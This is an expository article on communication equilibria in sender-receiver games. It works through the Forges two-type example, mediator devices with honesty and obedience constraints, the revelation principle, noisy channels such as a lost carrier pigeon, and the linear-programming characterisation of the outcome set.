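# Communication equilibrium in sender-receiver games: which outcomes a mediator can produce

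## The sender-receiver game and why direct talk can fail

A sender-receiver game is a model of advice in which the sender knows something that matters for a decision and the receiver makes the decision. Their interests only partly overlap, so the sender may have reason to distort the truth, and the receiver has reason to doubt what it hears. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2023) gives the examples of a seller who knows which buyers a product suits and of interest groups whose information reaches policymakers through a trade association. The formal study of such games goes back to Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), who modeled a sender who wants a somewhat different action from the one the receiver would choose.

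A communication equilibrium describes what can happen when the sender and receiver talk through a mediator. The mediator takes a confidential report from the sender and gives the receiver a recommendation, following a rule that both parties know in advance. It cannot check the report or force the receiver to follow the recommendation. The rule is a communication equilibrium if the sender does best by reporting honestly and the receiver does best by complying, each expecting the other to do its part. Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges developed the concept in the 1980s. What a mediator adds depends on what the two parties can achieve by talking directly. Sometimes they can achieve nothing, as an example with two types and three actions shows.

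### Types, beliefs and best responses

Chance draws the sender's type k from a finite set K according to a prior p(k) that both players know. Only the sender learns k. The sender can send messages but takes no other action. The receiver then picks an action j from a finite set J, and the game ends. The sender's payoff is U(k, j) and the receiver's is V(k, j). Neither payoff depends directly on the messages, so talk matters only if it changes what the receiver does.

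It can do that by changing the receiver's belief. Suppose type k sends message m with probability σ(m | k), and the receiver knows these probabilities. On hearing m, it revises the prior by Bayes' rule:

Pr(k | m) = p(k) σ(m | k) / Σ p(k′) σ(m | k′), where the sum runs over all types k′.

The numerator is the probability that the type is k and the message is m, and the denominator is the probability of m. Their ratio is the posterior probability of k given m. If every type sends m with the same probability, σ cancels and the posterior equals the prior, so m carries no information about the type. The posteriors must also average to the prior when each is weighted by the probability of its message. Economists call this condition Bayes plausibility, and it constrains all communication between the two players, honest or not. It implies that if one message makes type H more likely, another must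 make H less likely.

Given a belief q over the types, the receiver computes the expected payoff Σ q(k) V(k, j) of each action j and takes an action with the largest expected payoff, called a best response to q. If several actions tie, the receiver may take any of them or randomise among them. In the silent game, where nobody says anything, the receiver takes a best response to the prior.

### A game with two types and three actions

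The standard small example comes from *Correlated equilibria in a class of repeated games with incomplete information* (Forges, 1985). That paper studies an infinitely repeated game, but *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk* (Vida and Forges, 2011) points out that the results translate easily to a single round of talk followed by a single decision. *The Value of Mediated Communication* (Salamanca Lugo, 2016) uses the example in that form. The sender is type H or type L, each with probability 1/2. The receiver chooses among j1, j2 and j3. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

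| Receiver's action | If the sender is type H | If the sender is type L |
|---|---|---|
| j1 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| j2 | 0, 4 | 6, 4 |
| j3 | 4, 6 | 4, 0 |

Suppose the receiver assigns probability q to type H. Its expected payoff is 6(1 − q) from action j1, 6q from action j3, and 4 from action j2 whatever the type. It therefore prefers j1 to the safe action j2 when 6(1 − q) > 4, which means q < 1/3, and prefers j3 to j2 when 6q > 4, which means q > 2/3. Between these thresholds it chooses j2. It is indifferent between j1 and j2 at q = 1/3, and between j2 and j3 at q = 2/3. It never randomises between j1 and j3, because they give equal payoffs only at q = 1/2, where each yields 3 and j2 yields 4.

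A sender of type H likes j1 best, which the receiver chooses when it is confident of facing type L. Type H would therefore like to be mistaken for L. It gets 4 if the receiver recognises it and chooses j3, and it does worst if the receiver stays unsure and chooses j2. A sender of type L prefers the receiver to be unsure, because j2 pays it 6. It gets 4 if the receiver takes it for H and nothing if the receiver recognises it.

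With no communication, the receiver's belief stays at 1/2 and the receiver plays j2. Type H gets 0 and type L gets 6. These are the sender's interim payoffs, the ones it expects once it knows its type. The sender's ex-ante payoff is their average over the prior, 3. The receiver gets 4.

### Why talking changes nothing here

Cheap talk is the simplest form of direct communication. The sender learns its type and sends an unverifiable message that has no direct effect on payoffs, and then the receiver acts. Neither player can commit to a strategy beforehand. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides for a graduate course at MIT, gives three conditions for an equilibrium. Each type sends only messages that maximize its payoff, given how the receiver responds to each message. The receiver best-responds to its posterior after every message. The posteriors follow from Bayes' rule for every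 message that some type sends.

An equilibrium of this kind always exists, because the players can babble. If the receiver ignores the messages, the sender has no reason to make them informative, and if they are uninformative, the receiver is right to ignore them. The interesting question is whether a better equilibrium also exists.

The sender's condition implies that if a type sends two different messages, each with positive probability, it must get the same expected payoff from both. Otherwise it would drop the worse one. This requirement determines what direct talk can achieve in the Forges game. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, a survey of the field, calls the resulting incentive conditions "very demanding". They are hard to meet because the sender has to do its own randomising, and nobody can see whether it tossed a coin or followed the result.

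Full honesty is not an equilibrium, because both types gain by lying. If each type reports truthfully, the receiver answers "H" with j3 and "L" with j1. Type H then gets 4 but could get 6 by claiming to be L, and type L gets 0 but could get 4 by claiming to be H.

Vaguer messages also fail. Suppose type H sends message h with probability 2/3 and message l with probability 1/3, and type L does the reverse. After h the receiver puts probability 2/3 on H and is willing to play j3, and after l it puts probability 1/3 on H and is willing to play j2. Given those reactions, type L strictly prefers l, which gives it a payoff of 6 rather than 4, and type H strictly prefers h, which gives it 4 rather than 0, so each type always sends the message it prefers. The messages then identify the types perfectly, and the receiver responds to l with j1. This is full honesty again, where both types want to lie.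 Salamanca Lugo works through these steps and concludes that no message from the sender can move the receiver off j2.

Both attempts fail, and a short two-step argument shows that any other attempt would also fail, whatever the number of messages and however the receiver randomises.

Suppose first that, after some "low" message that the sender uses, the receiver plays j1 with probability x > 0 and j2 otherwise. The belief after this message is then at most 1/3, so type L must sometimes send it, earning 6(1 − x). Since posteriors average to 1/2, the sender must also use some "high" message that leaves the belief above 1/2. After the high message, the receiver plays j3 with some probability y, possibly zero, and j2 otherwise. Type L would earn 4y + 6(1 − y) = 6 − 2y from sending the high message. Since it is willing to send the low one, 6 − 6x ≥ 6 − 2y, or y ≥ 3x.

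Type H gets 6x from the low message and 4y from the high one. Since y ≥ 3x, the high message gives it at least 12x, twice as much as the low message, so it never sends the low message. Only type L sends it, so the receiver responds to it by playing j1 for certain. This makes x equal to 1, which requires y to be at least 3. But y is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the receiver never plays j1 in equilibrium.

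Now suppose that the receiver plays j3 with positive probability y after some high message. The receiver's belief after that message is at least 2/3, so the sender must also use a low message that leaves the belief below 1/2. At such a belief only j1 and j2 are best responses, and the previous step excludes j1, so the receiver plays j2. But type H gets 0 from j2 and 4y from the high message, so it never sends the low message. The low message therefore comes from type L alone, and the receiver's only best response to it is j1. This contradicts the previous step, so the receiver never plays j3.

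Hence in every cheap-talk equilibrium the receiver plays j2 after every message that the sender uses. Type H gets 0, type L gets 6, the sender's ex-ante payoff is 3 and the receiver's is 4, as in the silent game. The messages can still carry information. For example, one could leave the receiver's belief at 0.4 and another could leave it at 0.6. Neither belief would change the receiver's action, so both types would be indifferent between the two messages. Letting the players talk back and forth for longer does not help either. Forges reports that her 1985 example contains a payoff that a mediator can deliver but that no conversation can, regardless of the number of rounds.

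### What the sender could do with commitment

The vague messages failed because the sender, once it knew its type, no longer wanted to randomise as planned. The plan would work if the sender could commit to it, as in Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. Before learning its type, the sender commits to a signal, a rule that fixes the probability of each message for each true type. The receiver knows the rule, sees the resulting message, and can trust that the rule produced it. The receiver must still find its action optimal at its posterior, but the sender faces no incentive condition because it has nothing left to decide after committing.

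This turns the sender's problem into a choice among beliefs. By the splitting lemma, which goes back to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's work on repeated games in the 1960s, any set of posteriors that averages to the prior comes from some signal. The sender can therefore choose any such set and work backwards to the signal. To produce a posterior q with total probability ρ, each type k must send the corresponding message with probability ρ q(k) / p(k).

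In the Forges game, the prior of 1/2 can be split into posteriors 1/3 and 2/3, each with probability 1/2. By the formula, type H sends message h with probability (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2) = 2/3, and type L sends it with probability 1/3. These are the same vague messages as before. At belief 2/3 the receiver plays j3, which pays the sender 4 for either type. At belief 1/3 the receiver plays j2, which pays the sender 6 if the type is L and 0 if it is H, so the sender's expected payoff is again 2/3 × 6 = 4. This is one more than the sender can get from talk.

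No signal can give the sender an expected payoff above 4. If the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour, the sender's expected payoff at belief q is 6q when q is below 1/3, 6(1 − q) from 1/3 up to 2/3, and 4 from 2/3 onwards. This payoff never exceeds 4, so no average over beliefs can either. (In games where the prior cannot be split into beliefs that all give the sender the maximum payoff, the general method is concavification, which finds the smallest concave function on or above the payoff curve and takes its height at the prior.) The tie-breaking assumption matters little, because with posteriors of 0.34 and 0.67 the receiver strictly prefers j2 and j3 respectively, and the sender still gets about 3.98.

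The sender's gain of one is an average over its two types: type H gains and type L loses. Under this signal, type H expects 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, compared with 0 under silence. Type L expects 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 6 = 16/3, which is less than the 6 it would get under silence, so a sender that already knew it was type L would not agree to the signal. The receiver gets exactly 4 after either message, so the information is worth nothing to it.

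Persuasion does not require that last feature. Since the sender's payoff is 4 at every belief from 2/3 upwards, it can also split the prior into 1/3 and 1. Type L then always sends l, and type H sends each message half the time. The sender's ex-ante payoff is again 4, with 2 for type H and 6 for type L, while the receiver's rises to 4.5 because it sometimes learns for certain that the type is H. This signal also fails without commitment, but only type H would deviate, since it gets 4 from sending h and 0 from sending l.

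All of this therefore depends on the commitment, which is a strong assumption. Wolitzky writes that it is often inappropriate, and Salamanca Lugo calls it "overly restrictive". It requires both that the randomisation be carried out faithfully and that it be based on the true type. A laboratory test whose results nobody can suppress may meet both requirements. An adviser reporting what it privately knows meets neither, and could at best hire an outsider to do the randomising. The outsider can follow a fixed rule, but it knows only what the adviser chooses to tell it.

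Salamanca Lugo shows that in any finite game of this kind, the best payoff the sender can reach through such an outsider, who cannot verify anything, is at least its silent payoff and at most its persuasion payoff. Here those bounds are 3 and 4, which leaves open whether the sender can reach 4.

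## How the mediator works: reports, recommendations and two incentive constraints

The sender can reach 4 in the Forges game through a mediator, because the mediator runs a lottery that neither player controls.

### The procedure

Before play begins, the mediator commits to a device δ. For each type k that the sender might report, the device fixes the probability δ(j | k) of recommending each action j. Salamanca Lugo sets out the game that follows in roughly these steps:

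1. Chance draws the sender's type from the prior p, and only the sender learns it.
2. The sender reports a type to the mediator in confidence. The report may be false.
3. The mediator takes the lottery that δ assigns to the reported type and draws an action j from it.
4. The mediator recommends j to the receiver and tells it nothing else.
5. The receiver chooses any action it likes, and both players get the payoffs of the original game.

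Both players know δ, so the receiver can work out what a recommendation reveals about the sender's type. The receiver must not see the report, because it could then ignore the lottery and respond to the report, as if the players were talking directly. The sender must not be able to see the draw and ask for another one.

### Honesty and obedience

A device is a communication equilibrium if it satisfies two sets of inequalities. The first is honesty. For every true type k and every other type k′ that it might report,

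Σ δ(j | k) U(k, j) ≥ Σ δ(j | k′) U(k, j), where both sums run over the actions j.

The left side is the expected payoff of type k when it reports truthfully and the receiver follows the recommendation. The right side is the same type's expected payoff when it reports k′ instead. The lie changes the lottery from δ(j | k) to δ(j | k′), but the payoffs are still U(k, j) because misreporting doesn't change the sender's preferences.

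The second set is obedience. For every recommended action j and every alternative i,

Σ p(k) δ(j | k) V(k, j) ≥ Σ p(k) δ(j | k) V(k, i), where both sums run over the types k.

Here p(k) δ(j | k) is the probability that the type is k and the mediator recommends j. Dividing both sides by the total probability of the recommendation j turns these weights into the receiver's posterior, by Bayes' rule. The left side is then the receiver's expected payoff from obeying, and the right side is its expected payoff from playing i instead. The undivided form is handier because it also covers actions that the mediator never recommends, for which both sides are zero and the inequality holds.

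The sender compares lotteries assuming that the receiver will obey, and the receiver computes its posterior assuming that the report was true. The two inequalities together therefore mean that honesty and obedience form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing only its own behaviour.

In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) relates the two conditions to the older economic problems of adverse selection (getting people to share private information honestly) and moral hazard (getting them to act as planned when others can't monitor them). A sender-receiver game separates these problems because only the sender has private information and only the receiver acts. In games where the same player both reports and acts, the definition in Gerardi and Myerson (2005), *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication*,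 must also rule out combined deviations, in which a player lies and then disobeys in a way that exploits the lie.

### A device for the Forges game

Two types and three actions give two honesty inequalities and six obedience inequalities. The following device satisfies all of them, using the same probabilities as the vague messages that failed in direct talk. The last two columns give each true type's expected payoff from each report if the receiver obeys.

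| Report | Probability of j1 | Probability of j2 | Probability of j3 | Payoff if truly H | Payoff if truly L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "H" | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 8/3 | 14/3 |
| "L" | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 16/3 |

Reporting honestly gives type H an expected payoff of 8/3 and type L 16/3, the same as under the persuasion signal. Lying would give type H only 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 and type L only 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 6 = 14/3, so both types strictly prefer to be honest.

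The obedience constraint is only just satisfied. If the sender is honest, the recommendation j3 raises the receiver's belief in H to 2/3, and j2 lowers it to 1/3. At these two thresholds the receiver is indifferent between obeying and its best alternative, which is enough because the constraint requires only that obeying be no worse.

The sender's ex-ante payoff is therefore 4, the most it could get with commitment, so the mediator's inability to check the report does not lower the sender's payoff in this game. The receiver also gets 4.

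The receiver is always indifferent in this equilibrium, but the result does not depend on that. If the mediator recommends j3 with probability 0.6 after "H" and 0.25 after "L", and j2 otherwise, both types strictly prefer to report honestly, the receiver strictly prefers to follow both recommendations, and the sender still expects a payoff of 3.95.

In direct talk, these probabilities could not be sustained in equilibrium because type L could send whichever message led to j2. With the mediator, type L still prefers j2 to j3, but it can only choose between two lotteries over recommendations, and the better one yields j2 two times in three.

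### Why such simple devices are enough

A mediator could also accept vaguer reports, hold several rounds of questions, or pass on messages that don't recommend an action. By the revelation principle, whatever the players can achieve in an equilibrium of any more elaborate system, they can also achieve with honest reports and obedient actions.

To prove it, take an arbitrary communication system, in the form that Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024), in *Interacting mechanisms*, use for a more general model. The sender picks a report r from some set R. The system then draws a message m for the receiver from some set M with probability γ(m | r). Neither set needs to have anything to do with types or actions. Suppose the players have reached an equilibrium of this system in which type k sends r with probability ρ(r | k), and the receiver plays j after message m with probability σ(j | m). The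 resulting outcome is

φ(j | k) = Σ ρ(r | k) γ(m | r) σ(j | m), where the sum runs over all reports r and messages m.

Now suppose a mediator replaces the system and simulates each step. The mediator asks the sender for its type. It then uses ρ to draw the report that this type would have sent, γ to draw the message that the system would have produced, and σ to draw the action that the receiver would have taken. It recommends that action to the receiver. The mediator's device is therefore δ = φ, and if both players comply, each type gets the same lottery over actions as before.

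If type k reported k′, the mediator would simulate the strategy of k′ on its behalf. Type k could have obtained the same payoff in the original system by choosing its reports with the probabilities ρ(r | k′). Since its own strategy was a best response there, type k cannot gain by reporting k′ to the mediator, so the honesty constraint holds.

Suppose instead that the receiver would gain by playing i whenever the mediator recommends j. Then in the original system it could have gained the same amount by following σ but playing i whenever σ prescribed j. In that case σ would not have been a best response, so obedience must hold.

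The second half also follows from what the receiver learns. The recommendation j combines all the messages after which the receiver would have chosen j. Since j was a best response after each of those messages, it is also a best response when the receiver knows only that one of them occurred. The receiver learns no more from the mediator than from the original system, and may learn less. Myerson sums up the whole argument by observing that in equilibrium nobody can gain by lying to himself.

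The proof also works for multiple rounds. If the players can talk back and forth in the original system, the mediator simulates both players' complete conversation plans and recommends the final action. According to Salamanca Lugo, the principle covers devices with infinitely many stages, including stages before the sender learns its type.

Direct cheap talk is the special case in which the mediator passes on every message unchanged, so every cheap-talk outcome is also a communication equilibrium outcome. A mediator who ignores the reports reproduces the game without communication, so at least one communication equilibrium always exists. The revelation principle does not cover Bayesian persuasion, which involves no report and can reach outcomes that violate the honesty constraint.

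The principle makes the search much smaller. To find out whether a mediator could produce some outcome, it is enough to check the two sets of inequalities for a single table of probabilities, with one row for each type and one column for each action, instead of considering every possible set of reports, messages and strategies. The table is not meant to describe real advisers and brokers, who seldom work from one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper on that year's economics prize, explains that researchers first find the best direct device and then translate it back into a more realistic arrangement.

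The principle does not guarantee that the players will be honest and obedient. They can still babble with the device above. Both types then report "H", the receiver plays j2 whatever the mediator recommends, and the sender gets a payoff of 3 again. In another equilibrium, each type reports the other type and the receiver swaps the two recommendations, playing j3 when told j2 and j2 when told j3. This gives the same outcome as honesty and obedience.

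In sender-receiver games, a Nash equilibrium outcome cannot rest on a recommendation that a sensible player would reject. Nash equilibrium allows irrational behaviour only after events that have probability zero. Every sender type has positive probability, so any recommendation that the device can produce occurs with positive probability when the sender is honest. Gerardi and Myerson make the same point for all games in which every combination of types is possible. More care is necessary in other games. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, show that the revelation principle can fail for sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept that also requires sensible behaviour after unexpected events.

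### Where the concept came from

Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973. In the late 1970s several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it to settings where people have probabilistic beliefs about one another's information. Myerson's 1982 paper combined hidden information and hidden actions in one model, in which a principal, such as the owner of a company, coordinates agents to maximize its own payoff. Forges and colleagues point out that this model implicitly contains the communication equilibrium. If the principal has no action of its own and no stake in the outcome, it becomes a neutral mediator.

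Forges came to the idea from repeated games. In her 1985 paper, the source of the two-type example, she called it a "noisy channel" equilibrium. The general definition dates from 1986, when Myerson published his work on multistage games and Forges published *An Approach to Communication Equilibrium*.

Both were building on Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium of 1974, in which the players have no private information, so the mediator takes no reports and only obedience matters. An example in Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* shows what a mediator can do even without private information. Two players each choose x or y. If both choose x, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. If both choose y, the first gets 1 and the second gets 5. If the first chooses y and the second x, they get 4 each, and if the first chooses x and the second y, they get nothing. If they toss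 a public coin to choose between the first two outcomes, each can expect 3.

A mediator can do better by drawing one of the three good outcomes with equal probability and telling each player only its own action. If the first player hears "y", it thinks the other is equally likely to have heard x or y. It then expects 2.5 from either action, so it gains nothing by disobeying. Obeying is also optimal in the other cases, and each player expects 10/3 before hearing its recommendation. The plan works only because the mediator doesn't tell either player what the other has heard. A communication equilibrium also relies on the mediator to withhold information, but the mediator must first get that information from the sender, who needs a reason to provide it.

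### A pigeon that gets lost half the time

The mediator can be a noisy channel rather than a person. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) traces the idea that such a channel can improve communication to Myerson's 1991 textbook, where the channel is a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007), a blog post, gives the payoffs from a later handbook chapter by Myerson. The sender is type A or type B with equal probability, and each cell again lists the sender's payoff first.

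| Receiver's action | If the sender is type A | If the sender is type B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Y | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Z | −1, 0 | 0, 3 |

The receiver chooses X if it puts probability above 2/3 on A, Z if it puts probability below 1/3 on A, and the safe action Y in between. If it hears nothing, it plays Y, which gives the sender an average payoff of 1 and the receiver a payoff of 2.

If the pigeon always arrives, the receiver still always plays Y. Suppose type A sends the pigeon and type B does not. The receiver then knows the type, and plays X if the pigeon arrives and Z if it does not. Type B gets 0 from Z but would get 1 from X, so it sends the pigeon too. Partial honesty also fails, by the two-step argument from the Forges game with Z in place of j1 and X in place of j3.

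If the pigeon gets lost half the time, type A can send it, type B can stay silent, and the receiver can play X if the pigeon arrives and Y if it doesn't. An arriving pigeon proves that the type is A. No pigeon arrives with probability 1/4 because type A's got lost and with probability 1/2 because type B never sent one, so in that case the receiver's belief in A falls only to 1/3. At that belief Y and Z both give the receiver an expected payoff of 2, so the receiver is willing to play Y.

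The sender also has no incentive to deviate. Type A gets 1/2 × 2 = 1 from sending the bird and 0 from keeping it, while type B gets 2 from keeping it and only 1.5 from sending it. Using the unreliable bird raises the sender's average payoff across the types from 1 to 1.5. It also raises the receiver's payoff from 2 to 2.25, because the receiver now plays X in a quarter of all cases and gets 3 instead of 2 in those cases.

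The pigeon is a communication system with two reports (sending it or not sending it) and two messages (it arrives or it doesn't), so the revelation principle applies. The equivalent mediator recommends X or Y with equal probability if the sender reports A, and recommends Y if the sender reports B.

If the bird arrives with probability a, its absence leaves the receiver with a belief in A of (1 − a)/(2 − a). This equilibrium requires that belief to be at least 1/3, so a can be at most 1/2. Up to that point, both players benefit from a more reliable bird, since the sender's payoff is 1 + a and the receiver's is 2 + a/2. If a is higher, the receiver takes a missing bird as strong evidence of type B and plays Z, which leads type B to send birds too.

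### Why the sender cannot supply the noise itself

Noise makes honesty easier by limiting what the receiver can infer. Type B is willing to keep its pigeon at home because the sender can plausibly deny having done so, as Blume, Lai and Lim (2024) put it in *Mediated Talk*. The receiver's response to silence is then mild enough for type B to accept. Myerson (1987), in *Incentive Constraints and Optimal Communication Systems*, likewise finds that substantive communication in a game due to the economist Joseph Farrell requires some noise.

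The sender could not produce this uncertainty alone by having type A toss a coin and send a reliable pigeon only on heads. If the receiver believed type A did this, it would draw the same inferences as before. But type A gets 2 when a bird arrives and 0 when none does, so it would send the bird after tails too. The receiver would expect that, and a missing bird would again point to type B. A similar problem arises if type A can secretly choose a fitter bird that gets through three times in four. Type A would choose it, and the receiver's belief that the sender is type A after a missing bird would fall from 1/3 to 1/5.

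In these games, the sender would want to lie if there were no noise. Blume and colleagues give an example where the sender would instead be too clear. The example has two equally likely types, s1 and s2, and five actions.

| Receiver's action | If the sender is type s1 | If the sender is type s2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0, 10 | 1, 0 |
| a2 | 1, 0 | 0, 10 |
| a3 | 5, 9 | 3, 4 |
| a4 | 3, 4 | 5, 9 |
| a5 | 2, 7 | 2, 7 |

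Under silence the receiver plays a5, so the sender gets 2 and the receiver 7. A receiver that is certain of the type plays a1 or a2, which is very bad for the sender. A receiver that puts probability 2/3 on s1 plays a3, and one that puts 2/3 on s2 plays a4, and both players prefer this to silence. To create these beliefs, each type would have to send its own message two thirds of the time and the other type's message otherwise. But type s1 prefers a3 and type s2 prefers a4, so this plan fails in direct talk, as the vague messages did in the Forges game.

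The remedy is a machine that passes on the sender's message with probability 1/3 and otherwise picks one of the two messages by a fair coin. A message then comes through as sent with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The sender can now send a clear message, since honesty gives it 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 3 = 13/3, while lying gives it 11/3. The receiver gets 22/3 from following the message, strictly more than from any other action. Both players gain from using the machine. It would work equally well in the Forges game, where the lotteries have the same probabilities.

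Survey researchers have used noise of this kind since 1965, when Stanley Warner proposed it for embarrassing questions. In the version that Blume and colleagues describe, the respondent privately rolls a die. On a one to four, the respondent answers whether they have the embarrassing trait, and on a five or six, whether they have the ordinary one. People with the embarrassing trait then say "yes" two times in three, and everyone else one time in three. A "yes" therefore reveals little about any one person, but the overall share of "yes" answers still shows how common the trait is. But because here the respondent rolls the die, someone worried about how a "yes" looks can say "no" whatever comes up, and nobody will know. Lars Ljungqvist modeled the technique in 1993 and assumed that respondents get a psychological reward for telling the truth. Honest answers then require enough noise to keep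 the harm from a revealing answer below that reward.

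## The full set of outcomes and how to compute it

Each device so far has shown that one outcome is possible. The set of all possible outcomes, the game's outcome set, consists of the tables of probabilities that satisfy the honesty and obedience inequalities.

### A set with flat sides

Let K and J now stand for the numbers of types and actions. The table has K × J entries, which must be non-negative, and each row must sum to one. Each type can tell K − 1 different lies, so there are K(K − 1) honesty inequalities. The receiver can disobey each of J recommendations in J − 1 ways, so there are J(J − 1) obedience inequalities. The Forges game has eight of these inequalities in all, and a game with ten types and ten actions has 180 inequalities and 100 table entries.

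All these conditions are linear in the unknown probabilities, because they add up those probabilities multiplied by known payoffs and priors and never multiply one unknown by another. The obedience conditions are linear when written without the division used to compute the receiver's posterior.

Each linear inequality restricts the set to one side of a flat boundary. The points that satisfy all the inequalities form a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. Salamanca Lugo notes that this set is closed, bounded, convex and non-empty. It is closed because the inequalities are weak and so still hold in the limit. It is bounded because probabilities lie between zero and one, and non-empty because the mediator can always ignore the reports.

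Convexity means that any weighted average of two possible outcomes is also possible. To produce the average, the mediator tosses a weighted coin to choose between the two devices before it asks for a report. Honesty is optimal for the sender under either device, so it is optimal when the sender doesn't know which one is running. Similarly, a receiver told to play j would want to do so under either device, so it also wants to when it doesn't know which one is running. The mediator could therefore announce the result of the toss. Secrecy helps when one device slightly violates a constraint, because averaging it with a device that has slack in that constraint can satisfy the constraint overall.

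How much room there is varies from game to game. In notes titled *Dual Reduction and Elementary Games with Senders and Receivers*, Myerson calls a game elementary if some device satisfies every incentive constraint strictly, and observes that almost all the devices in the set then do so too. The Forges game is elementary. The notes also contain a game that isn't. It has three equally likely types: a "left" good type, a "right" good type and a bad type. The receiver has four actions:

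| Receiver's action | Bad type | Left good type | Right good type |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3, 0 | 9, 9 | 0, 0 |
| b | 0, 3 | 8, 8 | 0, 0 |
| c | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |
| d | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 9, 9 |

The receiver prefers a to b only if the left type is at least three times as likely as the bad type to have triggered the recommendation, and the same goes for d and the right type. So the bad type's total chance of getting a or d is at most one third of the sum of the left type's chance of a and the right type's chance of d, which is at most two thirds of the larger of those two chances. But the bad type could get the larger chance by claiming to be that good type. It will therefore lie unless both chances are zero, so no mediator can recommend a or d. The good types have to settle for 8, although they and the receiver would all prefer 9. Because a and d always have probability zero, the outcome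 set of this game has a lower dimension than the space of tables.

### Finding the best device

Maximizing the sender's ex-ante payoff, the receiver's payoff, or any weighted sum of the two over this set is a linear program, because the objective and the constraints are linear in the table. Standard software solves such problems routinely. At least one corner of the polytope always attains the maximum. Koessler and Skreta (2026), in *Informed communication equilibrium*, describe the device that maximizes the informed party's ex-ante payoff as the main object of interest in research on mediation.

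Myerson set out this approach in his 1987 article on Farrell's example. The incentive constraints are linear, so the best mediation plan can be found by solving a linear program, and by the revelation principle no other communication system can do better. Myerson also considers the case without moral hazard, where the receiver's obedience is not in doubt. Participation constraints then replace the obedience constraints, and require only that the players be willing to take part.

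The linear program can therefore show whether any channel would improve on a given one. In the pigeon game from *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps*, a pigeon that gets lost half the time already gives the sender its maximum of 1.5. The receiver gets 2.25 with that pigeon, but its best device would give it 2.5. In that device, the mediator recommends X with probability 2/3 and Y otherwise after report "A", and Z with probability 1/3 and Y otherwise after report "B". The pigeon can't implement this device because it can send only two signals, by arriving or not arriving, and the device needs three.

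### The whole set for the Forges game

The Forges game is small enough to map completely. Let a1, a2 and a3 be the probabilities of recommending j1, j2 and j3 after the report "H", and b1, b2 and b3 the probabilities after "L". Each row sums to one, so four numbers determine a device and the outcome set is a four-dimensional solid. Of the eight incentive inequalities, only four matter:

- Type L reports honestly: 3(b1 − a1) ≤ a3 − b3.
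- The receiver obeys j1 instead of playing j2: b1 ≥ 2a1.
- The receiver obeys j2 instead of playing j1: b2 ≤ 2a2.
- The receiver obeys j3 instead of playing j2: a3 ≥ 2b3.

Type H's honesty condition is 3(b1 − a1) ≤ 2(a3 − b3). Obedience requires b1 ≥ a1, so this condition follows from type L's. The other three obedience conditions also follow from those listed.

A corner of the solid is an outcome that is not an average of two others. To find the corners, we add the conditions a1 ≥ 0 and b3 ≥ 0 to the four above, which makes six. For each of the fifteen ways to choose four of the six, we solve those four as equations and keep the solution if it satisfies the other two. This gives seven different corners.

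| Device | After "H": j1, j2, j3 | After "L": j1, j2, j3 | Type H's payoff | Type L's payoff | Sender's average | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 8/3 | 16/3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/9, 2/9, 2/3 | 2/9, 4/9, 1/3 | 10/3 | 4 | 11/3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
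| 6 | 0, 2/5, 3/5 | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 4.125 |

Every communication equilibrium outcome of the game is a mixture of these seven. Direct talk can produce only the first, in which the receiver always plays j2.

The payoff pairs for type H and type L are therefore mixtures of the seven pairs in the table. They fill a pentagon with corners (0, 6), (2, 6), (8/3, 16/3), (10/3, 4) and (3, 4), which come from devices 1 to 5. The pairs from devices 6 and 7 lie inside it. In every equilibrium, type L gets at least 4 and type H gets at most 10/3, less than the 4 it would get if the receiver could see its type.

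Device 3 is the one from the previous section. Device 2 uses the persuasion signal that left beliefs of 1/3 and 1. It is arguably better, because the sender's average payoff is still 4, its maximum, but the receiver gets 4.5 instead of 4. It is also better than silence for type H and no worse for type L. Because the mediator runs the lottery, type H can only choose between an even chance of j3 and no chance, so it reports honestly. Type L gets 6 by being honest and 5 by lying.

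Type H does best under device 4, which sometimes recommends j1, type H's favourite action. The receiver will play j1 only if the device recommends it at least twice as often for type L as for type H. Recommending j1 more often for type H therefore means increasing its frequency for type L by twice as much, and type L gets nothing from j1. Device 4 recommends j1 to type H as often as possible without giving type L a reason to lie, so type L gets 4 whether it lies or tells the truth.

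### The receiver's best device

The receiver earns 6 when its action fits the type (j3 for H, j1 for L) and 4 when it plays the safe action, j2. Suppose the mediator recommends j3 with probability x after "H" and j1 with probability y after "L", and j2 otherwise. The receiver's expected payoff is then 4 + x + y, so it wants x and y to be as large as possible.

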